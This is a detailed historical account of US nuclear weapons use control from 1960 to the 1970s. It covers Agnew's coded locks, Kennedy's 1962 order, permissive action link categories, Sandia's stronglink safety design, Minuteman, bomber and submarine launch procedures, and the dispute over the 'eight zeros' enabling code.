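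In November and December 1960, members of the congressional committee that oversaw the nuclear programme visited 15 sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In Germany they found fighter-bombers on quick-reaction alert, with American bombs under their wings and German pilots to fly them. *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015) reports that the protection against a rogue pilot was a lone US soldier with an automatic rifle at the end of the runway, whose job was to shoot if a pilot tried to take off with a bomb.

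Agnew recalled a less certain sentry in a documentary by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons (Burr 2014, *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*). Agnew asked him what he would do if the pilots ran out to take off and nobody had told him it was all right. The sentry did not know, so Agnew advised him to "shoot at those things", meaning the bombs. In another version, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. In all three accounts, American control of a nuclear weapon depended on one soldier's judgement and aim.

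The visitors also found a bomb whose safety wire someone had pulled out and pushed only partway back in. The wire was meant to keep a small propeller from turning in the airflow and arming the bomb while it was still on the aircraft.

Representative Chet Holifield, who led the trip, later called the US role "just a token custody" at a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He had worried about sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, and about officers seizing the weapons in what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". One base relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

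### Agnew's coded switch

Agnew proposed a switch to restore the barrier lost when sealed-pit weapons put the core permanently inside the bomb. He worked with Donald Cotter, who managed Sandia's work on the Mark 7 bomb, one of the types that allied aircraft carried. A January 1961 memorandum outlined the design. Engineers would put a small decoder in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon and run a cable from it to a socket near the surface, where custodians could send in a code. The decoder's output switch would interrupt the weapon's arming circuits and complete them only when the right signal arrived.

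Agnew took an early version to a closed hearing in Washington. Two custodians had to attach the control unit and dial in a four-digit code, and each knew only two of the digits. The switch inside then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock as its gears turned. Garwin notes that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had already called for such a lock in 1958, but Agnew did not learn of Iklé's report until 2012.

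Sources disagree about the device's original name. Garwin gives "preventive action link", and Holifield was still calling it the "prescribed" action link in 1962. Bellovin, a computer security researcher, calls it the "prohibited" action link in his 2004 lecture slides, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. The military services disliked the sound of these names, and "permissive action link" was a concession to them.

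### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The argument continued after the change of name. The Joint Chiefs of Staff held that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and they put readiness first. Officers also resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted with their own weapons.

Holifield arranged for Agnew to meet Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, and Wiesner took up the idea. His memorandum of 29 May 1962 accompanies the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which Kennedy signed a week later. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political demand for US control, keep American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a tense crisis or in combat, and make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign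 power that had seized it by force. He thought existing safeguards already partly achieved the first aim, but he did not think anyone could fully achieve the last until engineers had developed weapons that destroyed themselves when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

The proposed protection varied by weapon. Longer-range missiles and most aircraft bombs would get an electromechanical lock with a preset numerical code. Bombs that could not easily take one would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For some weapons, including short-range missiles and the 8-inch artillery shell, custodians would keep the arming plugs in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had nothing to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small battlefield missile that troops might carry close to the front.

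He gave Kennedy five options, which differed in how many weapons they covered.

| Option | Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons assigned to allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
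| III | All weapons assigned to allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | Option III, plus weapons of US forces committed to NATO, except those on US systems in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Option IV, plus US weapons based in Britain and on carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option on 6 June 1962 and ordered urgent research into more advanced devices. In March 1963 a National Security Council memorandum, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), put the programme among the country's most urgent. Garwin, a physicist who helped Wiesner speed the project through the White House, recalls that they worked out the full price only later. At $20,000 for each of 7,000 weapons, it came to $140 million, six times the estimate Kennedy had seen.

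The congressmen who had started this thought Kennedy had gone too far. Holifield had wanted a defence against saboteurs and mutinous allies, and he saw no need for locks on American ships, where they might cause an "operational obstruction or delay". General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed with him at the September hearing. Lemnitzer expected communications to be tenuous in a nuclear war, and he did not want American troops to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. He warned that a hastily adopted device could leave the United States "disarmed in effect".

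Wiesner answered part of this. He wrote that the lock was so simple that experts now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less reliable. He conceded that a weapon would not work if the number never arrived, but called this a problem of communication and management. Any headquarters that could send an order to fire could send the number with it. If necessary, the president could release the number to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore both the readiness and the level of control of 1962. The lock did not settle who should be able to fire the weapon, and the president could change that from one day to the next.

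Kennedy's order had little effect on the first crisis after it, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks, although even the cheapest option would have covered them. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs tell the US commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Some weapons in the region still had no locks when Greece and Turkey clashed in 1974. According to Bellovin, half of the locks in service in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap.

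### Why the services accepted the locks

In 1961 Agnew moved to Paris as scientific adviser to NATO's commander. Friends in the Department of Defense had urged him to go, hoping he could overcome NATO's opposition to the device. The argument that worked was about deployment and had little to do with distrust. Garwin writes that an Air Force commander realized he could deploy his weapons more widely if they had locks. Bellovin likewise reports that the generals accepted the locks once they saw they could put tactical weapons near the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

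Kennedy had halted the dispersal of weapons to allied forces after he read the congressional report on the 1960 inspection. The lock gave the services a way to resume it, which was a gain for "always", as dispersal had been in the 1950s. The lock had improved both readiness and control, in the terms of the Joint Chiefs' objection, but only because control had been the obstacle to dispersal.

In *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, Elliott (2005) makes the strong claim that permissive action links, though meant to restrain the use of nuclear weapons, "actively promoted" their spread. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock makes a captured weapon a hundred times less likely to be usable, and that confidence in locks leads commanders to put twice as many weapons in the field. The danger from capture still falls fiftyfold, but twice as many weapons could fall off a truck or burn in a crashed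 aircraft, and a coded lock gives little protection against such accidents.

### Picking the lock and going round it

An attacker can defeat a lock by finding the code, which engineers call picking, or by getting past the lock without the code, which they call bypassing. Each method needs a separate defence.

The early electromechanical locks allowed unlimited attempts. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief making one attempt every thirty seconds could try them all in about three and a half days. Elliott reasons that this was acceptable while the weapon stayed in fairly secure custody, since a rogue officer would not have had enough time, but that the lock offered little protection once a weapon had been stolen. Designers responded with longer codes and a limit on wrong attempts. If a lock allowed five tries, for example, a guesser would have one chance in 2,000 against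 a four-digit code, one in 200,000 against six digits and one in 200 billion against twelve.

The limit on wrong codes can reduce readiness. A modern lock disables its weapon after too many wrong codes, and the weapon then has to go back to the factory. A crew that garbles the code under attack could therefore disable its own weapon, and a saboteur could do the same without knowing the code.

The designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock. The first locks were attached to the weapon's electrical system, and engineers recognized that a skilled person could wire around them. To hide the switch, they buried it deep in the weapon and gave it misleading markings that only the manual explained. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on an indestructible lock and began trying to build a weapon that would ruin itself if anyone interfered with it. By 1964 they had shown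 that the approach would work. Bellovin quotes a designer who compared bypassing the lock in later weapons to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". In these weapons a protective skin surrounds the lock or the whole device, and piercing it causes damage that nobody can repair in the field.

By the 1980s specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off one of the newest weapons without its code. Outsiders cannot test that belief. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, had been more cautious in 1976, when he told Congress that the programme would "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation.

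The letters by which engineers classify the locks run from A to F, though the published lists have no category E.

| Type | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Blocks a socket, a circuit or access to the arming controls; in some versions two people each know part of the number |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch inside missile warheads, which crews open with a portable unit |
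| Category B | 4 digits | Unlocking from an aircraft cockpit; crews can also check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limit wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | A longer code and a limit on wrong tries; some accounts leave it out, and it may be a late form of B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes for one weapon, so that one message can unlock a chosen group; other codes serve for training or for disabling the weapon |
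| Category F | 12 digits | A much longer code and microelectronics; too many wrong tries disable the weapon as well as locking it |

Elliott writes that categories D and F can also disable a warhead violently, perhaps on a remote command. The method is secret.

How the lock works inside the weapon is also secret, and Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, presents his ideas as guesses. He thinks the lock most likely controls switches on the high-voltage path to the detonators. In early models these may have been rotors like those in the cipher machines of the Second World War, since engineers in 1962 understood that technology well. Newer locks may use a microprocessor to control the switches. He also considered whether the code might decrypt the timing of the detonation sequence, but found no published evidence for it. A retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency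 has said that Kennedy's order led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s, years before academics did. Bellovin could not confirm that either, and he points out that codes of 6 or 12 digits are too short for any known public-key system. He ended his research without "anything definite" on how the locks work. The lesson he drew for computer security was to find the single path that every use must take and block it there.

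### Devices against accidents

A coded lock is a form of use control, which protects a weapon against people, while safety devices protect it against fires, crashes and faulty wiring. The two can sit in the same circuit and look alike, but only the lock depends on secrecy, because a thief can learn and try again. Secrecy offers no protection against an accident, so the signal that operates a US weapon's safety switches is unclassified, as Bellovin notes.

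An accident near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 showed why this second kind of protection was needed. A B-52 bomber broke up in the air with two hydrogen bombs aboard. One fell much as it would have in an attack. Its parachute opened, its arming sequence began, and the accident defeated all but one of its safety mechanisms. The remaining one was a simple switch, still in the safe position because nobody in the cockpit had set it to arm.

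That bomb had two weaknesses. Sensors that confirm a real delivery by detecting the release and the fall offer little help when an accident reproduces both. A switch that closes on an ordinary electric current might also close when a damaged cable touches the wrong wire. A better design would require evidence of both human intention and flight, in forms that a wreck could not produce by chance.

Over the following years, Sandia's engineers developed such an arrangement, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It encloses the parts that fire the detonators in a barrier against stray electricity. Current can enter only through the stronglinks. Elliott describes a stronglink as a mechanical maze and the pattern of pulses that opens it, called a unique signal, as the route through it. The signal usually has 24 steps, each one of two kinds, and in the strictest designs a single wrong step jams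 the mechanism permanently.

A sequence of 24 two-way steps has 2²⁴ possible patterns, so a burst of purely random pulses would have about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching the right one. Accidents also generate nonrandom pulses, such as the regular chatter of a loose contact. Designers therefore avoid patterns with repeats or symmetry, and they balance the two kinds of step. They also ruled out a keyboard as the source. If one keystroke produced several steps, a few stray signals could imitate much of the pattern, and if a crew had to type all 24 steps separately, they would make too many mistakes.

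The two stronglinks in a modern weapon, one for human intention and one for flight, work in series. According to Elliott, the signal for the flight link must first pass through the intention link. A bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft may follow a perfect trajectory, but its flight link stays locked without a person's signal.

No barrier survives every fire, so engineers add weaklinks. These are parts the weapon needs to detonate, designed to fail early under stress, such as capacitors that break down at a fairly low temperature. They sit close to the stronglinks so that both are exposed to the same heat, and the weapon should become inoperable before its barrier fails.

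The limit of one premature nuclear detonation in a million crashes or fires dates from March 1968, when Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set out the standards in a letter that appears in Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, the laboratory's internal history. Analysts judged that a single stronglink would fail to isolate the weapon less than once in a thousand such accidents. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

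1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

This figure would be too low if the same cause could make both links fail. If the second link failed in one out of ten of the accidents that defeat the first, for example because both melt at the same temperature, the combined chance would be 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit.

Experience cannot confirm a figure like one in a million. The official number is based on engineering analysis and component tests. Elliott counts dozens of accidents with US nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. That record is reassuring, though most of the accidents involved older designs. Even if each of fifty accidents had carried a one-in-fifty risk of detonation, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent.

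The services resisted this work too. In the early 1970s Glenn Fowler and Robert Peurifoy of Sandia briefed officials on the dangers remaining in the stockpile, and passed round circuit boards that had burned in accidents. They warned that heat could set off a weapon's battery and arm it, and they worried most about loaded bombers on runways. Burr reports that military officials thought there was "enough safety" already, and that the briefing took years to affect what the Air Force deployed. Cotter, Agnew's partner on the coded lock, was by then a senior Pentagon official. Several people told the journalist Eric Schlosser that Cotter was hostile to the briefing, though the narrator of Sandia's film says only that Cotter found it sobering.

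Stronglinks also cannot stop an accident from detonating the conventional explosive around the core and scattering plutonium, as happened with two bombs at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and all four aboard a B-52 that crashed near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Since the late 1970s the laboratories have had explosives that withstand fire and impact far better, but these are heavier for the same power. The Navy declined to use them in the W88 warhead for its Trident missiles because the extra weight would have reduced the missiles' range or the number of warheads each could carry.

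### Who holds the codes

When weapons have coded locks, the always/never dilemma becomes a question of who holds the codes. If one headquarters keeps them all, Elliott writes, its destruction or a loss of communications could make the entire stockpile useless. Distributing the codes further down the chain of command raises the chance that someone will steal or misuse them. Cotter described the same choice in 1987 and said planners had given high priority to the force's survival.

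A hypothetical example shows how large the trade-off can be. Suppose an attack destroys any one code store with probability 0.5, and a thief or traitor gets into any one store with probability 0.001. With a single store, the force is paralysed in half of all attacks. With ten separate stores, the chance of losing all of them in an attack falls to about one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one leaks rises tenfold, to about one in a hundred.

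In practice the United States has distributed the codes fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons. Air Force bases hold them in encrypted form, and staff have orders to make them among the first things they destroy in an emergency. Bellovin suggests that the message authorizing an attack could carry the key that decrypts them. If he is right, every base could hold copies that are useless to a thief, and only the short key would need close protection. That would reduce the problem, but someone would still have to decide how many people could send the key.

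The card a president carries holds only authorization codes and cannot unlock a weapon. President Jimmy Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's, and the FBI accidentally took President Ronald Reagan's after he was shot. In both cases, the immediate danger was that the president might be unable to prove his identity.

Long codes also take time to send. A 12-digit number contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to send over the slowest radio link to submerged submarines, which Bellovin puts at one bit a minute. A commander who expects delays like that has a motive to defeat the lock in advance. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, said Strategic Air Command had done so by setting the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, a claim the Air Force disputes.

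### After the weapons are unlocked

Wiesner had pointed out in 1962 that the president could restore the old state of readiness by releasing the code to the custodians. He meant this as reassurance, but it is also the lock's main limitation. Once the people holding a weapon have the code, a permissive action link no longer stops them from using it. The remaining safeguards are orders, training and any checks in the launch procedure, as they were on the German runway in 1960. Leaders are most likely to release codes when war seems close and they fear losing contact with their forces. Wiesner's third aim was to prevent unauthorized use in those same conditions, during a tense crisis or in combat, and the lock can serve that aim only if leaders withhold the code when the argument for sending it is strongest.

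Selective codes reduce the difficulty, because a president who wants to strike a few targets can order the release of a code that enables only certain weapons. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner 2020) examines what might happen next with long-range missiles. Technicians unlock the permissive action links on the missiles' warheads before mounting them, so the relevant lock is a second one, on the launch system. After a limited strike order, crews can fire only the missiles named in the order.

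But the president has reasons to release more than that. A missile may fail, a new target may appear, or, if the president is about to board a helicopter, communications may fail before the enemy responds. The president may therefore send codes for follow-up strikes with the first order, or even the universal code that unlocks every missile. As Blair and colleagues describe the system, Strategic Command and the Pentagon's command centre can then transmit further launch orders without new authentication from the president. The procedure relies on the officers to follow the president's guidance. A submarine crew that had lost contact could also fire again without any further message.

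Relocking the missiles is slow. If the fighting pauses and the president rules out further strikes, they stay unlocked until they have new codes. The National Security Agency must issue the codes, and couriers must carry them, with the associated equipment, to every missile base and submarine. Blair and colleagues estimate that the change often takes a full day at a missile base. Submarines may need days or weeks just to return to port. Crews can relock some bombs from the cockpit, but that depends on the cooperation of the people the lock is supposed to restrain.

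No limited nuclear war has tested this procedure, and Blair and colleagues base their scenario on how the system works in peacetime. They conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes, because no design can provide both the flexibility that a limited war would demand and tight control throughout it. A defender of limited options could reply that a president may send only the selective codes and accept the risk of losing contact. A president could do that, but with nuclear weapons already exploding, he or she would be accepting the risk of a failed order that Lemnitzer described in 1962.

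## Launch crews, bombers and submarines: control by procedure, 1960s to 1990s

The locks that Kennedy ordered in 1962 were for weapons in and around Europe. The long-range missiles and bombers at home, and the submarines at sea, relied for much longer on procedures that split each launch among several people and gave each of them something to check. These procedures restrain a crew that already has the ability to fire, so they depend on the crew's willingness to follow them. They add little if everyone checks the same thing.

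### How a Minuteman crew launches

The Air Force has kept long-range Minuteman missiles ready in underground silos since 1962. Their crews work away from the silos, in buried launch control centres. Each squadron of fifty missiles has five centres, with two officers on duty in each. Each centre is responsible for ten missiles but can command all fifty.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how an order would have reached one of these centres, Delta One in South Dakota. An alarm sounds, and a coded message comes over the speaker. The officers compare its authorization code with the code in a sealed envelope, called an authenticator. They keep the authenticators in a safe with two locks, and neither officer can open both. If the codes match, each officer takes a launch key and straps into a chair. They then begin a countdown in which the commander reads out letters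 and the deputy repeats them.

The crew must also enable the missiles, because a missile will not respond to a launch command until it has received an enabling signal. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, quotes a code specialist who compares this step to cocking a pistol. The crew then enters a war plan number from the order, and this number selects one of the targets already stored in each missile's memory. Finally, the two officers turn their keys at the same time. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person cannot turn both.

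Those two key turns count as a single vote. A launch normally takes a second vote, from a crew in another centre or from an airborne command post, so four officers in two places usually have to act. The launch is then automatic. Gas generators push the 80-ton door off each silo and the missile leaves in under a minute, after which nobody can redirect it or call it back.

Procedure also had to cover a missile that began to launch without an order. Blair (2015) quotes the 1962 crew manual on an alarm that meant about half the conditions for launch were already met. The crew could prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, according to Blair, the remaining measure was to park a truck on the silo lid with the gearbox in neutral and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. Security teams parked trucks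 on silos several times during the Cold War, but no missile took off.

### When only one centre survives

Under a strict two-vote rule, a squadron could not launch its missiles if an attack destroyed four of its five launch centres, so the designers added a slower route for a single vote. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, explains that one crew's vote starts a timer of at least thirty minutes and launches all fifty missiles when it runs out, unless another surviving crew vetoes the launch. Early crews could set the timer themselves. A later modification removed that ability but kept the timer.

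In the terms of the earlier calculation, this is a 2-of-5 rule that becomes a 1-of-5 rule after a delay if nobody objects. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack destroys each centre with probability 0.8. The 2-of-5 rule fails if fewer than two centres survive, which has probability 0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74. The 1-of-5 rule fails only if all five are lost, which has probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. The lower figure holds only if a lone crew stays alive until it can vote and the missiles survive until the timer runs out.

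In peacetime the same delay protects against a rogue crew, because four other crews have half an hour to stop it. If each had an independent 0.1 chance of failing to act, all four would fail one time in 10,000. But they need working links to the missiles. On 23 October 2010 a fault cut communication between a control centre in Wyoming and fifty missiles for nearly 45 minutes (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*). The Air Force said the public was never in danger, and nobody had cast a launch vote. But a fault that cut off all the other centres for that long would outlast a thirty-minute timer and block their vetoes.

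One captured or unwilling crew could also use its veto to block a squadron from carrying out a proper order. Wiese reports that several centres can therefore override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch. If only two centres remain and one vetoes, the other's single vote cannot override it.

If every ground crew is dead, an aircraft can send the launch command. According to a description quoted in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, crews send the missiles what amounts to a stand-down order every six hours. If a crew does not answer the prompt within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept commands from the air. They still do not launch until someone aboard the aircraft orders it.

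### Bombers that turn back

Bombers on the ground were easy targets, and a commander who waited for certainty might lose them all. In the 1950s the Air Force used a procedure called "fail safe", which allowed bombers to take off before anyone had decided to attack. The European Leadership Network (2025) quotes the Air Force chief of staff's description of a force that could launch with "positive assurance that it would not continue to the target unless specifically instructed". The bombers flew to set points, which Blair places at the edge of Soviet radar coverage, and turned back if no further order came.

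Under fail safe, a crew whose radio breaks flies home. Under recall, the arrangement in Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders, the same crew would attack because no message had stopped it. Fail safe makes "always" harder to guarantee, because an enemy can send the whole force home by jamming the radio or destroying the transmitters.

The bombers then depended on the system that alerted and directed them. In 1961, while studying the Minuteman, a group under the engineer James Fletcher came across "a dangerous defect in the primary alerting system" for the bombers, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961). The group reported the defect to Air Force headquarters and presumed somebody was fixing it.

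Until the mid-1970s, no lock enforced the turn-back rule. Bellovin's page at Columbia University dates coded switches on the bombers to about 1976 or 1977. According to Blair, ground crews kept the permissive action links on the bombs active in storage but cleared them when they loaded an alert aircraft. From then on, the protection was a coded switch in the cockpit that controlled the bomb bay. The switch stopped an aircrew from dropping a bomb without the code, but it would have been less help against a thief who took a bomb off the aircraft.

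### Submarines and the cooperation of the crew

For decades, American ballistic-missile submarines carried everything their crews needed to launch their missiles. According to Bellovin, the Navy left out coded locks because an enemy was unlikely to capture a submarine, no foreign troops had custody of its weapons, and a code might not reach it underwater. The Navy relied instead on several keys, announcements over the public address system, and the participation of most of the crew.

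John Weinstein, a Navy official, set out the submarine launch rules in an article for the Naval Submarine League in the late 1980s, using two unclassified memos. The captain, the executive officer (the second in command) and a two-person team each verified the launch message separately. The team held the keys to the fire control system, the captain alone held the launcher keys, and the weapons officer held the firing key. The captain and executive officer both had to authorize the launch, and the captain could stop it at any point.

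According to one of the memos, from 1984, no captain was "empowered" to fire without authorization from the president or a successor. Although this limited the captain's authority, the crew still had the ability to fire. That ability was divided among enough people that a captain could not fire alone, but a captain could do so by persuading or deceiving the others, who were all subordinates living and training under the captain's command. The captain also had a stronger veto over a launch than any Minuteman crew, since no other vessel could override a refusal.

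Commentators disagreed about whether launch orders would reach the submarines. Weinstein held that any order sent from Washington would get through, because aircraft, ships, satellites and shore stations would all transmit it on different frequencies. He wrote that contact with submarines on alert had been virtually unbroken for two decades. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) argued that communication problems would probably keep submarines from fulfilling their role even if the new systems worked as advertised.

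Weinstein's confidence that orders would arrive weakens the Navy's case against codes, because a code can arrive with the order, as Wiesner pointed out in 1962. If no order arrives, a crew that follows the rules cannot fire anyway, unless it has permission in advance, like the sealed letters that British prime ministers leave for their submarine captains. A lock would add some risk, because a longer message is easier to lose or garble, but much less than the Navy implied.

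The change came after the Cold War. Secretary of Defense Richard Cheney chartered a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to review the whole system against two requirements, which its members called "assure/assure-against". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) reports that the committee looked at coded devices for all nuclear weapons at sea. By then the threat of a massive surprise attack had almost disappeared, so a failed order seemed a smaller danger. The Navy finished adding the devices to its missile submarines in 1996 or 1997. Some of the keys are now kept in safes that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order.

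The committee also studied devices that would destroy a missile after launch. These would have let commanders call off a missile attack already under way, much as they could with bombers, but an enemy who learned the signal could have used it to stop a real attack. Little is public about what the committee recommended or what the Pentagon did about it.

| Force | Whose cooperation a launch takes | If no further message comes after launch or takeoff | Outside code needed since |
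|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | Two officers in each of two centres, or one pair after a delay | The missile flies on | 1977 |
| Bombers | The aircrew | The aircraft turns back | About 1976 or 1977 |
| Submarines | The captain, the executive officer, the weapons officer and most of the crew | The missile flies on | 1996 or 1997 |

### The eight zeros

The 1977 date for the Minuteman has long been argued over. Blair, who served as a launch officer in the early 1970s, said crews in those years unlocked their missiles with the code 00000000, which they all knew. News reports in 2013 led the House Armed Services Committee to ask the Air Force about this claim. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

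The Minuteman code worked a coded switch that kept the missile from being launched, though people often retell the story as one about permissive action links, the locks on warheads. Bellovin's page mentions the zeros in its account of how slowly the Pentagon fitted those locks, but it also distinguishes them from coded switch systems, which keep an armed weapon from being launched or released. The journalist Eric Schlosser, whom Blair quotes, wrote that the coded switch of the late 1970s "unlocked the missile, not the warhead". The code enabled a launch but did not prove that the order came from the president, so it was an enabling code, although Nextgov's article calls it an authorization code.

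Blair answered the Air Force with its own documents. In the technical manual in force in June 1973, the enabling panel's eight thumbwheels stand at 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist has a crew member turn one switch to "enable" and contains no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual adds a step in which the crew enters an unlock code before turning the switch. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 explains that the command was "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centres and installing panels that worked only with a code sent in the launch order.

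This evidence settles the more important half of the dispute. Before 1977, a crew needed no outside code to enable its missiles, as Strategic Air Command's own historian recorded. Commonplace Facts (2020), a blog, quotes more of the Air Force's reply, which describes codes that are not stored in the launch centres. Blair objected that the reply described the system after 1977, and that the Air Force had let Congress believe this system was older.

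It is less certain that the zeros were literally the code. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the panel that sent the enabling command. The panel may have held its own secret code, and the zeros may have been just the wheels' resting position. If so, the Air Force's statement would be technically true, but the crew would still have had everything it needed. This reading is an inference, and Blair, who worked with the panel, remembered the zeros as the code itself.

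Even then a lone officer could not have started a war, because a launch still required two keys and a second vote, and other crews could still veto it. But launch officers operated all of these safeguards, and they needed nothing from anyone outside the missile fields to launch.

Before the first Minuteman went on alert, the Fletcher group had recommended a separate enabling system, independent of the launch command network, to keep each missile disabled until an order came over the main alerting system. The crews did get an enabling step, but for about fifteen years the code was already in the room with them, so the step gave no independent protection. By Blair's account, McNamara was shocked to learn of this long after he had left office, because officers had assured him that the locks were in place. The locks were in fact installed, so a civilian inspecting the panels would have found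 nothing missing.

The manuals give no motive, but an episode from the missile's first weeks indicates that its commanders worried most about it failing to fire. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, expected war within days and ordered the wing at Malmstrom in Montana to find a way to launch its first Minutemen. The Malmstrom Air Force Base history recounts that technicians had not finished testing the missiles and that airmen had to "kluge the system". Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports that Scott Sagan found evidence that officers there had rigged the missiles so that they could launch them independently. Only the first group of missiles was in service, so there was probably no second centre to cast the other launch vote.

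The reason for finally moving the code out was also practical, as Strategic Air Command wanted to cut its Minuteman crews by a third. According to Nuclear Companion, a specialist history site, it did so under a programme called Rivet Save, which shortened shifts from 36 hours to 24 and let one of the two officers sleep during them. Blair writes that officers had already been sleeping on duty, against the rules, and that the Air Force had ignored it. To permit this openly, the Air Force needed a substitute for the second officer's watch, and it used the outside code that civilians had wanted for safety.

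### Screening the people

All these procedures depend on most of the people who carry them out being reliable. The Department of Defense tries to ensure this through the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens the health, mental state, conduct, finances and loyalty of everyone who works with nuclear weapons. Supervisors keep watching for changes after people qualify. A suspension is not a punishment, so in principle people have less reason to hide a problem.

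Wiese explains that the programme removes both people who might launch without an order and people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Removing the first group serves "never", and removing the second serves "always". But a screener may not be able to tell an officer who would balk at a mistaken order from one who would balk at a proper one. Training, like screening, produces officers who respond alike. *Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016) reports that each new Minuteman officer went through 25 to 30 simulator sessions, some of which ended with the launch of a whole squadron.

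Screening has missed a good deal of misconduct. NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes* reports that in 2014 an Air Force drug investigation among launch officers uncovered cheating on their monthly certification exams, and the service decertified 92 of them. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. Most were presumably minor, but some were deliberate breaches of the safety rules. Neither record involves an attempted launch, but the cheating shows that officers who had passed the screening broke rules together, and a two-person rule is least effective against collusion.

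### Separate checks and repeated ones

The two purposes of the two-person rule conflict, because having officers watch each other is a good defence against sabotage but makes their decisions less independent. Air Force policy requires each person to know the task well enough to spot a wrong move by the other, so the two must keep each other in view. The Fletcher group, however, wanted a simple barrier between the officers during a launch so that they could not see each other, presumably to stop one from prompting or threatening the other.

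When several people read the same message, they mostly repeat a single check. A second officer may notice a bad code that the first missed, but more readers don't help if an enemy has the genuine codes, because every reader would correctly find that the codes match.

Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander on a Titan II missile crew who had passed the screening, gave launch codes and attack options to the Soviet Union. Blair points out that the whole nuclear force, on land and at sea, used the same ones, so Cooke weakened a check that thousands of other officers performed. The material included the word that marked a message as a war order, which meant Soviet listeners could have recognized an attack order before American crews had authenticated it.

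Authentication also does not help if the wrong person sends a valid order. Bellovin quotes a general who served under Power and worried that Power "was not stable" and could, under certain conditions, launch the force. A go code from Power would have passed every test in the launch centres. The crews could not check the judgement behind an order. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

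The second launch centre is a more independent check because its crew works elsewhere with its own equipment, although that crew reads the same order and has had the same training. The outside enabling code protects even better against a rogue crew, since officers who have agreed among themselves to fire still need a code that only a distant headquarters can send. The code does not protect against a false order from that headquarters or from someone imitating it.

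In the 1990s a Pentagon investigation found that hackers could have taken over the main radio station that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. According to Blair, the Navy rewrote its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force did not do the same for its Minuteman crews, because a surprise attack might have destroyed their missiles during the delay.

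## Retaliation if the leadership is killed, 1970s to 2026

In 1977, Strategic Air Command removed the enabling code from its Minuteman launch centres, which left the crews dependent on a headquarters that an enemy could destroy. This made a rogue launch harder, but it also gave Soviet planners another reason to target the few people who could send the code. Over the next few years, several American analysts argued that the command system was more vulnerable than the missiles.

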